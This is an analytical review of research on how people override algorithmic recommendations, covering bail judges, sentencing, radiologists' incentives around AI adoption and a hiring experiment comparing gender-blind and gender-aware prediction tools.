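The Kentucky results are better evidence that recommendations change judges' incentives than that blame is the reason they do. Judges might also have deferred to the legislature's view that courts used money bail too often, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason. The evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, New York judges told courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

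The study also does not show whether the judges had previously been too harsh, because it measured bail decisions and not what defendants did after release. The legislature wanted more leniency than judges had been showing. It recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing rate.

### When better AI threatens paid work

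Professionals may also resist a tool because it threatens their income. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model this for services such as reading X-rays. They study how doctors influence the rules for using AI, not whether a doctor overrides it in a particular case. In their model, "adoption" is the share of cases in which a public or private insurer switches coverage to care that uses AI, and the "adoption gap" is the value to patients, after costs, of extending AI to one more case.

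In the model, providers earn a fixed profit from each human review, and AI first helps with parts of the review and only later replaces it. Providers keep the savings from AI assistance. They lobby a policymaker who cares about their profits and the value to patients, while an independent body requires only as many human reviews as are best for patients. Extending AI to more cases adds less and less value for patients.

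The next table applies the model's formulas to a review that earns providers $50 in profit and an AI that saves them $25 on each report it assists with. The policymaker weights a dollar of patient value twice as heavily as a dollar of provider profit.

| Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Provider gain per case | Adoption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | $5 | −$2 |
| 84% | 50% | −$4 | $2 |
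| 98% | 84% | −$18 | $9 |
| Almost 100% | 98% | −$24 | $12 |

With the weakest AI, providers gain from its use and lobby for more of it than is best for patients. As the AI improves, they lose more from displaced reviews than they save, and begin to oppose it. Coverage then stops even though extending it to one more case would still benefit patients. The value that patients miss out on grows with each improvement, although the number of cases that use AI may still rise.

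Opposition never begins if the savings are at least as large as the profits lost. It begins earlier if hospitals keep the savings while doctors lose the fees. A policymaker who also controls the number of required reviews can reduce opposition by requiring human reviews that cost patients more than they are worth.

Fooken and colleagues present no new data and say that their examples do not identify anyone's motives. In 2020, US professional bodies for radiology supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation. This fits the model, but these bodies also argued that the AI's performance might vary between hospitals, which would be a good reason to keep human review. Software that helps radiologists read mammograms spread after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found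 no improvement in accuracy. This suggests that payment may affect adoption, but it does not show that lost income causes opposition.

The model predicts that doctors paid per review will oppose autonomous AI more than salaried doctors will, but nobody has tested this. Even if the prediction is true, it may not explain overrides, because a radiologist who earns the same fee whether or not the report agrees with the AI has no direct financial reason to reject its advice on a particular scan.

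## Separating beliefs from tastes in a hiring experiment

Arna Wömmel, an economist at the University of Hamburg, designed a hiring experiment to measure how much people override recommendations because of their beliefs and how much because of their tastes. Participants stated their beliefs about each candidate before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction, then decided whom to hire, with their own bonus at stake. A year before the main study, Wömmel (2023) had outlined in *Algorithmic Fairness and Human Discretion* the question of how people react when they learn that a tool leaves out gender, and whether their own biased beliefs about men and women influence that reaction.

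### A tool with nothing to correct

In a preliminary study in July 2024, 400 US adults took two similar 20-question tests in maths and science. One test stood in for the job, and anyone who scored in the top half was a "top performer". The score on the other test predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.68. Gender barely predicted it, and men made up 50.7% of the top half.

Eight of the 400 became the candidates. Each of the four men had a "twin" among the four women, with the same level of education and the same kind of birth month (odd or even). Wömmel fitted a simple statistical model to data on the other 392 people, using their education, gender, birth month and score on the other test. The model then labelled each candidate a "top" or "low" performer. All eight labels were correct, and twins received the same label.

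This design rules out two good reasons to override the tool. Participants saw only a short CV with a candidate's gender, education and birth month, so they had no useful private information. The tool also made no errors for them to correct. Following every label earned the most money and treated men and women identically.

However, participants did not know that all eight labels were correct. They learned only at the end that the model was right for 74% of workers in general. Suppose a tool is right with probability a, whichever label it gives, and its label is evidence independent of the CV. Following the label is then the best choice for any candidate whose prior is between 1 − a and a, here 26% and 74%. The average prior was about 57%, so someone who knew the 74% figure would still have done best to follow the label for most candidates.

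### Paying people to say what they believe

Participants estimated each candidate's chance of being a top performer, then saw the labels and could revise their estimates. To encourage honesty, Wömmel paid them using the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A computer draws a random number X between 0 and 100. If the participant's estimate is above X, the participant wins $5 if the candidate is a top performer. Otherwise, the participant wins $5 with probability X%.

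Suppose a participant believes that a candidate has a 70% chance. If he says 50% and the computer draws 60, he gets a 60% chance of winning when he could have had 70%. If he says 90% and the computer draws 80, he bets on the candidate at 70% and gives up an 80% chance. An honest answer always gets him the better of the two bets. In general, if he believes p and says r (both between 0 and 1), then:

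chance of winning $5 = rp + (1 − r²) ÷ 2

The chance of winning the prize is highest when r equals p. The rule works for both cautious people and risk-takers, because there is only one prize and everybody prefers a better chance of winning it. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* also says that the rule does not require people to be indifferent to risk.

The incentive is weak. Under the formula, an estimate that is 20 points too low reduces the chance of winning by only two points, worth 10 cents. People may also fail to see why honesty benefits them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that this rule took participants more time and effort than simply asking them, and produced somewhat less accurate answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a different payment rule and found that explaining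 the incentives made answers less truthful and pulled them towards the middle of the scale. Wömmel told participants that honesty was in their interest and put the details behind a link, which may have limited this problem.

Misreporting of this kind should be about equally common whichever tool people use, so it cannot easily explain a difference between tools. It is a bigger problem for identifying tastes, because the test for taste depends on whether an estimate is just above or just below 50%.

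### Three versions of the same tool

The main study took place in September 2024 with 1,251 US adults. Of these, 451 used a gender-aware tool, 451 used a gender-blind tool whose description included the line "Gender is not included," and 349 used a tool that included gender but not birth month. Since neither gender nor birth month predicted performance, removing them did not change any labels.

In the model by Gillis and colleagues, blind and aware tools give the recruiter different figures. Wömmel's tools gave identical labels, so any difference in behaviour must come from how participants interpreted those labels. This would be hard to show with data from a real company, because removing an input usually changes the predictions too.

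The version without birth month is a placebo, a treatment that resembles the real one but lacks the ingredient under study. If people distrust any tool that leaves something out, they should also react to a missing birth month. Wömmel took the idea of using birth month from an earlier hiring experiment. *When gender discrimination is not about gender* (Coffman, Exley and Niederle, 2018) found that employers avoided workers from a lower-scoring group even when a neutral characteristic defined the group.

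The placebo leaves it unclear whether people react to the blind tool because of its apparent political purpose or because they believe it lacks useful data. Gender is a sensitive attribute, but some people also expect it to predict maths scores. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents on average put the chance that a top performer was male at 56%, and the chance that one was born in an odd-numbered month at 50%. A version of the tool without education data could separate the two explanations, because people expect education to matter but seldom see it as sensitive.

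### Hiring for real money

Participants then decided whether to hire each of the eight candidates, and one decision could count for payment. Someone who did not hire the candidate kept $2.50. Someone who did received $5 if the candidate was a top performer and nothing otherwise. Hiring therefore pays on average when:

$5 × p > $2.50, or p > 50%

The candidate also received a small fixed payment if hired, so participants could act on their tastes by helping a real person or withholding money from them. Doing so cost participants little. Hiring someone with a 45% chance loses 25 cents on average if the decision counts, and each decision had only a one-in-16 chance of counting.

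### How participants reacted to the blind tool

Wömmel's main analysis covers the 728 participants who, before seeing any labels, rated men at least as highly as women on average. In this group, the labels changed beliefs by 0.088 log-odds less when the tool was blind (p = 0.071). The difference is small, since a participant who would have ended at 75% with the aware tool would have ended at about 73% with the blind one. The reduction was no larger among those who expected men to do better. Removing birth month had no detectable effect.

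Participants also thought the blind tool was less accurate. Across the full sample, they guessed on average that it would label 62.4% of workers correctly, compared with 65.6% for the aware tool and 64.7% for the placebo. All three guesses are well below the true figure of 74%. Under the rule for when to follow a label, someone who thinks a tool is 65.6% accurate should follow it for any candidate with a prior between about 34% and 66%. At 62.4%, the range shrinks to 38% to 62%. A participant who gave a graduate a 64% chance and then saw the label "low" should therefore reject the graduate with the aware tool but hire them with the blind one.

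The effect on hiring was clearer. Wömmel compared how each participant treated the two members of a pair of twins. The odds of hiring only the man were 63% higher with the blind tool than with the aware tool (p = 0.021). They were 6% higher with the placebo, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). The increase seemed larger among people who expected men to do better, although this evidence was weaker (p = 0.089).

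The 63% figure refers to odds and does not mean that men were 63% more likely to be hired than women. The published results imply that participants hired only the man in roughly 60 of 1,044 pairs with the aware tool and 94 of 1,048 with the blind one, an increase from about 6% to 9%. The effect on overall hiring was smaller. With the blind tool, participants hired 51.1% of the men and 48.6% of the women, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.256). With the aware tool, they hired 50.0% of the men and 50.4% of the women. These overall comparisons ignore that each man had a twin, so they are less sensitive than a test based on pairs.

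### Who the main analysis leaves out

Wömmel excludes from the main analysis the 523 participants (42% of the sample) who rated women higher than men on average, because some of them may have wanted to look unprejudiced. But Wömmel counts a gap of less than half a standard deviation, about 4 or 5 percentage points, as no substantial difference, and by that definition only 22% of the sample favoured women. Nearly half of the excluded participants therefore showed no substantial difference in their ratings, yet participants who rated men higher by an equally small amount stayed in.

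This exclusion narrows the group to which the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison between tools unfair, because participants stated these beliefs before they learned which tool they would use. The 63% figure also leaves out the 177 pairs in which a participant hired only the woman. This second exclusion is more troublesome because participants made those choices after using the tool.

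Suppose the blind tool only makes people less consistent. With the aware tool, they hire only the man in six pairs out of 100 and only the woman in another six. With the blind tool, both figures rise to nine, so men gain no advantage over women. But if an analyst deletes the pairs in which only the woman got the job, the odds of hiring only the man rise from 6:88 to 9:82, an increase of 61%, which is almost exactly the published effect.

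The published hiring rates suggest that this did not happen among the 728. Pairs in which participants hired only the woman stayed between 60 and 70 with both tools, while pairs in which they hired only the man increased. The exclusion still makes the result harder to trust than an analysis of all pairs would be.

Wömmel also published results for the full sample, counting pairs in both directions. The "lead for men" in the table is the share of pairs in which participants hired only the man, minus the share in which they hired only the woman.

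| Effect of the blind tool, compared with the aware one | Main analysis (728 people) | Everyone (1,251 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of belief change | 0.088 log-odds smaller (p = 0.071) | 0.042 smaller, not significant |
| Perceived accuracy of the tool | 3.3 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Favouring men in hiring | Odds of hiring only the man 63% higher | Lead for men 0.8 points higher, not significant |
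| Extra effect for each standard deviation of belief that men do better | Odds a further 31% higher (p = 0.089) | Lead for men a further 5.3 points higher, significant |

On average, the blind tool did not detectably increase discrimination against women. The 95% confidence interval for the change in men's lead runs from about −2 to +3.5 points.

The last row measures how strongly participants acted on their prior beliefs about gender. With the aware tool, a participant whose prior gap was one standard deviation (about 9 points) more favourable to men gave men a lead that was 2.7 points larger. With the blind tool, the same difference in belief increased the lead by 8 points. Participants therefore acted on these beliefs roughly three times as strongly when the tool ignored gender. The average effect is nevertheless close to zero because about as many people expected women to do better as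 expected men to do better, and the two groups moved in opposite directions. The difference between the tools in the last row is stronger evidence than the 63% figure because it uses every participant and every pair.

### Comparing the analysis with the registration

Researchers register their plans before a study so that readers can tell which tests they chose in advance. Wömmel's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists changes in beliefs and discrimination in hiring as the main outcomes, and includes the question of whether the effects on them depend on prior beliefs about gender. The interaction in the last row of the table was therefore planned.

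The public part of the entry does not mention excluding participants who rated women higher, or pairs in which only the woman got the job. The private part may cover these exclusions. Wömmel later wrote that the excluded group was larger than expected, which suggests at least some intention to exclude it. The main analysis of beliefs also leaves out cases in which a participant moved in the opposite direction to the label, but including them did not change the estimate.

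Wömmel added the placebo on 26 September 2024, 20 days after the registered start of the study and four days before its registered end. The planned sample rose from 700–900 people to 1,100–1,350. The addition does not affect the comparison between the blind and aware tools, which was in the original plan. But if the placebo group joined later than the others, people were not assigned to tools purely at random, and the placebo is a weaker control than it appears. There is also no direct test of whether the odds of hiring only the man differed between the blind tool and the placebo. Such a test is needed because one effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant.

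Removing birth month, which was meant as a placebo, unexpectedly appeared to reduce discrimination among people with strong beliefs about gender (p = 0.014). Wömmel suggests that these participants found the tool more credible once it used only inputs they considered relevant. The result could equally be due to chance, since the analysis tested many combinations of tools and beliefs.

### Why people might correct a blind tool

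Participants who relied more on their own beliefs with the blind tool may have been reasoning sensibly from a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks men are better at maths can assume a gender-aware tool has already accounted for this. If the tool ignores gender, the same person may think its label overrates women and underrates men, and correct for that.

The results for beliefs seem to contradict this explanation, since the blind tool weakened updating by about the same amount whatever people thought about gender. But Wömmel measured how far each estimate moved, which can miss changes in the gap between men and women. Suppose a participant gives a man a 60% chance and his female twin 50%, and then sees that both are "top". The participant might end at 75% for both, or at 79% for the man and 71% for the woman. The average movement in log-odds is about the same either way, but only the first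 outcome removes the gap.

A better test would compare the gap between twins after participants had seen the labels, then check whether the blind tool still affected hiring among participants who gave both twins the same chance. If the effect disappeared, it would have worked through beliefs. Wömmel collected the data for both steps, but the published hiring analysis adjusts only for participants' beliefs before they saw the labels.

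In *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022) show how the second step works. Wömmel modelled the experiment closely on theirs, in which 515 UK residents judged male and female candidates who had taken a maths and logic test. After stating a prior, each participant saw five clues about a candidate, each correct 70% of the time, and then decided whether to hire. Women were 6.9 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar men. Among candidates about whom participants held the same final belief, the difference was 2.3 points. It fell to 1.5 points once the researchers also accounted for what someone who updated perfectly would have believed.

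They attribute about 39% of the original gap to correct updating from unequal priors, another 39% to errors in updating, mainly conservatism, and the remaining 22% to tastes or other unexplained causes. The errors harmed the strongest candidates most. After five favourable clues, a perfect updater would have given both men and women a chance of about 98% or more, but participants hired 96% of these men and only 81% of these women.

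Wömmel also found that participants were most likely to hire only the man when the label conflicted with the candidates' education, as when the tool labelled two people without degrees "top". The odds were then roughly two to three times as high as when the label and education agreed. Wömmel interprets this as confirmation bias, in which people accept a prediction that fits their expectations and discount one that does not. But mixed evidence also leaves people close to the 50% threshold, where a slight preference or a careless answer can lead them to hire only one of the twins. The pattern disappeared in the full sample when Wömmel also counted pairs in which only the woman was hired, as one would expect if close cases led to unequal treatment of both men and women.

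### How many choices reflect taste

Beliefs do not explain everything participants did. About 26% of them hired at least one candidate they had given less than a 50% chance after seeing the label. The group sizes show that this figure, too, refers to the 728 people in the main analysis. The percentage did not differ reliably between the three tools.

Wömmel attributes these choices to taste because they tended to favour women, whereas random mistakes should have favoured neither sex. When participants rated both twins below 50%, 11.1% of them hired only the woman at least once, and 7.6% hired only the man (p = 0.032). The blind tool moved hiring in men's favour within this group, so a taste for hiring women cannot explain its effect.

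The 26% figure does not show that a quarter of participants discriminated by taste. It includes anyone who hired both twins at 45%, which treats them equally and may reflect a wish for both to be paid. Others may have made a slip, or stated 48% when they thought 52%. These hires made up about 5% of all decisions. If everyone had been equally likely to make such a slip, about 34% of participants would have made at least one in eight decisions. Carelessness could therefore produce a figure as high as 26%, though the actual hires were concentrated in fewer people than chance would predict. The difference between 11.1% and 7.6% is a better guide to how common a taste for one gender was.

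The printed instructions also give two different rewards for not hiring, $2.50 in the introduction to the hiring task and $1 in the text for the decision screen. This may be an error only in the printed version. But if participants saw and believed the lower figure, hiring any candidate with more than a 20% chance would have raised their expected earnings, and most of the choices attributed to taste could have been attempts to earn more.

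The measure also excludes the central case, a recruiter who rejects a woman despite thinking she will probably succeed. Rejections are harder to interpret because hiring is risky, while the alternative is a certain $2.50. Campos-Mercade and Mengel calculate that, with the same payoffs, a risk-averse person might hire only candidates whose chance of success is above 70% or even 84%. A participant who rejects a woman at 65% may therefore just be cautious. But caution applies equally to men, so comparing how often participants hire men and women they rate as equally likely to succeed avoids this problem.

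Coffman and colleagues isolated tastes in a different way. As *Preference-based hiring decisions and incentives* describes, they compared equally able workers whom employers saw labelled either by gender or by birth month. Employers were more likely to hire women, and less likely to hire men, when the label revealed gender. Both experiments therefore found a taste in favour of women, but participants lost very little from a wrong hire, so the results are weak evidence about the tastes of managers who will have to work with the people they choose.

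### The distance from full adoption

Wömmel does not report the share of labels that participants overrode, but the twins give a minimum. Both members of a pair had the same label, so anyone who hired only one must have overridden a label. In the main analysis this happened in about 380 of 2,912 pairs, or 13%. Every label was correct, so each of these overrides cost the participant $2.50 if the decision counted. The total number of overrides was probably higher, since participants could also have rejected both "top" twins or hired both "low" ones.

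Most of this unequal treatment would have happened with any of the tools. By the same rough reconstruction as before, participants treated twins differently in about 12% of pairs with the aware tool and 15% with the blind one. On these figures, replacing a blind tool with an aware one would prevent only about a fifth of the unequal treatment.

### Improving the experiment

Participants in the experiment showed little prejudice before seeing any labels, giving men an average chance of 57.6% and women 56.7%. A replication could create a larger gap by giving a randomly chosen half of participants information that favours men. Campos-Mercade and Mengel did something similar by telling all their participants that 65% of top performers were men. The figure was true but misleading, because about two-thirds of the people who had taken the test were men. Their participants then gave men an average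 chance of 52% and women 43%.

Random assignment would also show whether beliefs about gender cause people to resist a blind tool. In Wömmel's data, people who expected men to do better may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they used the tool, such as their politics or how carefully they read the instructions.

The descriptions also need rewording. The line "Gender is not included" may have made participants think more about gender, and the placebo could not test for this because its description drew attention to birth month. A replication should mention gender just as prominently in the aware version, for example by saying "Gender is included." It should also recruit all groups at the same time and publish in advance a plan to keep every participant and count pairs in both directions.

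Asking participants for some estimates twice would show how often they cross the 50% line by accident. Varying the payment to hired candidates would help separate generosity from a preference for one gender, since generous participants should hire more people of both genders when the payment is higher.

Finally, a replication could use professional recruiters and a tool that mislabels some candidates. Participants in the original experiment could not improve on the labels, so it could reveal only harmful overrides. If the recruiters could also read a reference from a former employer, the same method would show whether they can tell which labels to reject.

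## Measuring the quality of overrides in courts and child protection

Wömmel knew how all eight candidates had scored and could count every override in that experiment as a mistake. Researchers who study courts have less information. Court records show whether a defendant released before trial later missed a hearing or was arrested again, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. It affects child protection too, since an office learns much less about the families it chooses not to investigate.

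### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a judge and a tool would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants. Both would release the same 70 people and detain the same ten. Of the other 20, the judge releases ten whom the tool would detain, and detains ten whom the tool would release. An analyst wants to know whose choices lead to less misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the people released.

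| Group | Defendants | Misconduct, as the analyst assumes | Misconduct, if the judge had good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the tool would release | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| **Judge's misconduct rate** | 80 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| **Tool's misconduct rate** | 80 | 10% | 15% |

The third row is a guess, because those ten people were in jail. The analyst assumes they would have behaved like the other 70 people the tool would release, one in ten of whom committed misconduct, and concludes that the tool is safer. But the judge may have detained them for a reason the tool could not take into account, such as a threat against a witness. If five of the ten would have committed misconduct, the judge is safer.

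When a court assigns cases almost at random, as in the New York City bail study by Arnold and colleagues, strict and lenient judges see a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then estimate the misconduct rate that would result from following the tool's release recommendations. Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of the defendants whom the tool would release, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90% of this group, and the rate is 12%. If the trend continues, the rate would be 13% for a judge who released the whole group, as the tool would. The estimate relies on the trend continuing up to 100%, which requires little extrapolation if some judges already release nearly everyone in the group.

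*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an influential 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used differences in leniency between judges. The study simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had made pretrial decisions instead of judges, and estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Stricter judges picked their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk, rather than detaining the next-riskiest people. However, the study compared judges with an algorithm that had not advised them, so it could not show whether judges override advice well.

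### Bail judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in which judges did receive an algorithm's advice. The 62 judges decided these cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest on separate scales from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

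Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. These rates do not measure the quality of the overrides. Judges may follow a recommendation because it shifts the blame for a bad outcome, as Albright's results from Kentucky suggest, or because an election is near.

The quality of overrides is easier to measure in this city for two reasons. By law, its judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so they had the same objective as the tool. They also usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that the researchers could read. The report contained facts that the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from a court officer.

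A judge may override a tool just because the judge is stricter or more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

cost of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 75% who have the lowest scores from the tool. The loss is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but uses a different cutoff for release. It is positive if the judge's overrides lead to riskier people being released in place of safer ones.

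On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The figure for random release is less certain than the figure for the tool. Its standard error of 14 points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 97%, whereas the share of judges who did worse than the tool is probably at least 78%. Most judges also had too few cases to measure their individual performance reliably. But the differences between judges were more than luck, since after allowing for statistical noise, judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half.

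Judges can do worse than chance only if they detain people who are safer than those they release. Among the defendants released in this city, 15.9% committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since 83% of defendants were released, this implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. This inference is fragile because the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Releasing everyone would also lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but raise the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants who come before the court.

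The researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges cared more about violence than about missed hearings and were better at preventing it. With these weights, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The result also depends little on extending the trend to 100%. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the full range of possibilities for everyone else, at least 87% did worse. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the data would have been consistent with any share from 0% to 98%.

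Rambachan (2024) reached a compatible result with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg and colleagues' data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly better where those mistakes occurred, but whether it was better to replace all decisions depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

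### What the more accurate judges do differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues labelled judges "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who were probably no better than the tool, but its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the tool's. The low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above the tool's.

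The high-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, at the same levels of risk and for similar defendants, so their success did not come from deferring to it more. The two groups also did not differ reliably in experience, gender, race or political affiliation. The only background characteristic that predicted skill was a career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

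The researchers then built a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that the tool used. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the tool. But the high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come from something the models left out, most likely how the judges used private information.

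The written reports gave some clues about that information. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both facts did predict misconduct.

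Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendants. High-skill judges did not detectably change their decisions. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

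In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various facts mattered when they set money bail. High-skill judges put less weight on demographic facts, mainly race, and more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The sample is small, but the answers fit the court records, which show that low-skill judges required money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

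These orders may prevent misconduct. For example, a defendant who gets treatment for an addiction may be less likely to miss court. Some high-skill judges may therefore have lower misconduct rates because they do more to prevent misconduct, even if they are no better at predicting which defendants are dangerous. Ranking defendants more accurately by risk would not reproduce that advantage.

### Sentencing in Virginia

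Judges who sentence convicted offenders have several lawful aims, unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who had only one. They may consider how much punishment someone deserves, whether a sentence will deter others, and the risk that the offender will commit another crime.

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when they did. Judges were lenient towards young offenders, which worked against the tool's method of choosing whom to imprison, because young people reoffend more often and risk tools therefore usually give them higher scores.

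Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft, and their chances of reoffending are 50% and 25%. A judge who only wants to prevent crime has more reason to imprison the 19-year-old. But many people think that the young are less to blame, and that prison does more damage early in life. On this view, youth is a reason for mercy even though it also makes the 19-year-old riskier. A judge can therefore accept both percentages and still spare the 19-year-old prison without making a mistake.

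The same override would be a mistake if the judge spared the 19-year-old in the false belief that young people seldom reoffend. Researchers cannot distinguish these two judges using sentencing records, but they could if they asked the judges to estimate the risk before passing sentence.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. However, the simulation assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which is the analyst's assumption in the table above. If judges had imprisoned people partly because of warning signs that the tool missed, reoffending would have risen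 by more than the simulation estimated.

### Racial differences in overrides

In Virginia, Black offenders received longer sentences than expected from the tool's advice, even though race is not a lawful reason for a harsher sentence. This pattern is harder to defend than leniency toward young offenders.

In Kentucky, the racial gap in pretrial detention grew after judges began to use risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites two reasons from an earlier paper by Albright. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The first reason can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, because white defendants will benefit more from advice to be lenient if it has more effect in counties where most defendants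 are white.

Comparing people who are equally likely to commit misconduct is a stronger test of bias than comparing override rates. Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for white and non-white defendants in the mid-Atlantic city, again using the near-random assignment of judges. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release than the tool would have had. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, although they did not eliminate the gap.

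This result and the effect of the shocking cases both count against the idea that judges gave up accuracy for racial fairness. After judges heard a shocking case, their release rate fell by about 10 percentage points for non-white defendants. For white defendants it fell by less than one point, which could have been due to chance.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, cite a 2024 review in which Lawson and colleagues examined 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently once courts use them. But the review also found few high-quality studies, so it is weak evidence that such differences are absent.

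### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the tool, so their results cannot show whether it helped them. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score helps judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first to randomise whether a judge sees a modern risk score. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, for every arrest, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

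The score is based on nine factors, including age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula turns the score into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a "signature bond", a promise to return to court. Some people who are given cash bail pay it and avoid jail.

The judge's mistakes are partly hidden here too, since nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in mistakes anyway. Imagine 1,000 arrests in each group, with these results:

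| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 150 | 160 |

Because chance alone decided who was in which group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of them, and so must have required cash bail unnecessarily from 20 fewer. Mistaken signature bonds rose by ten, so the total number of mistakes fell by ten. In general:

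change in mistakes = change in mistaken signature bonds − change in correct signature bonds

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and about 76% with it. The share of people who had to post cash bail barely changed, from 25% without the score to 26% with it.

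When the judge saw the recommendations, the pattern of overrides was much like the one in the mid-Atlantic city. The judge rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond.

The score did not detectably reduce mistakes, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This was true for men and women, and for white and non-white arrestees. Seeing the score also did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override. The earlier 2020 analysis, which needed stronger assumptions, had found hints that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, without affecting racial bias.

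The study may have found no effect because the score changed few decisions, or because the same judge handled cases with and without it. A judge who learns from the scored cases which kinds of defendants receive high risk scores could apply that knowledge to the unscored cases, making decisions in the two groups more alike. The researchers assume that this did not happen. They included only each person's first arrest to make the assumption more plausible, but a judge could still learn general patterns from other defendants' scores.

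### How the Wisconsin algorithm would do alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what it recommended in every case, and they lacked the necessary outcomes only in the 8% of cases where the judge had required cash bail and the algorithm would not have. They therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the algorithm.

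Even in the best case, the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail from more people than the judge did, and the difference was particularly large for non-white arrestees. It was not reliably better at avoiding mistaken signature bonds. The judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one new violent crime. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the algorithm was clearly preferable.

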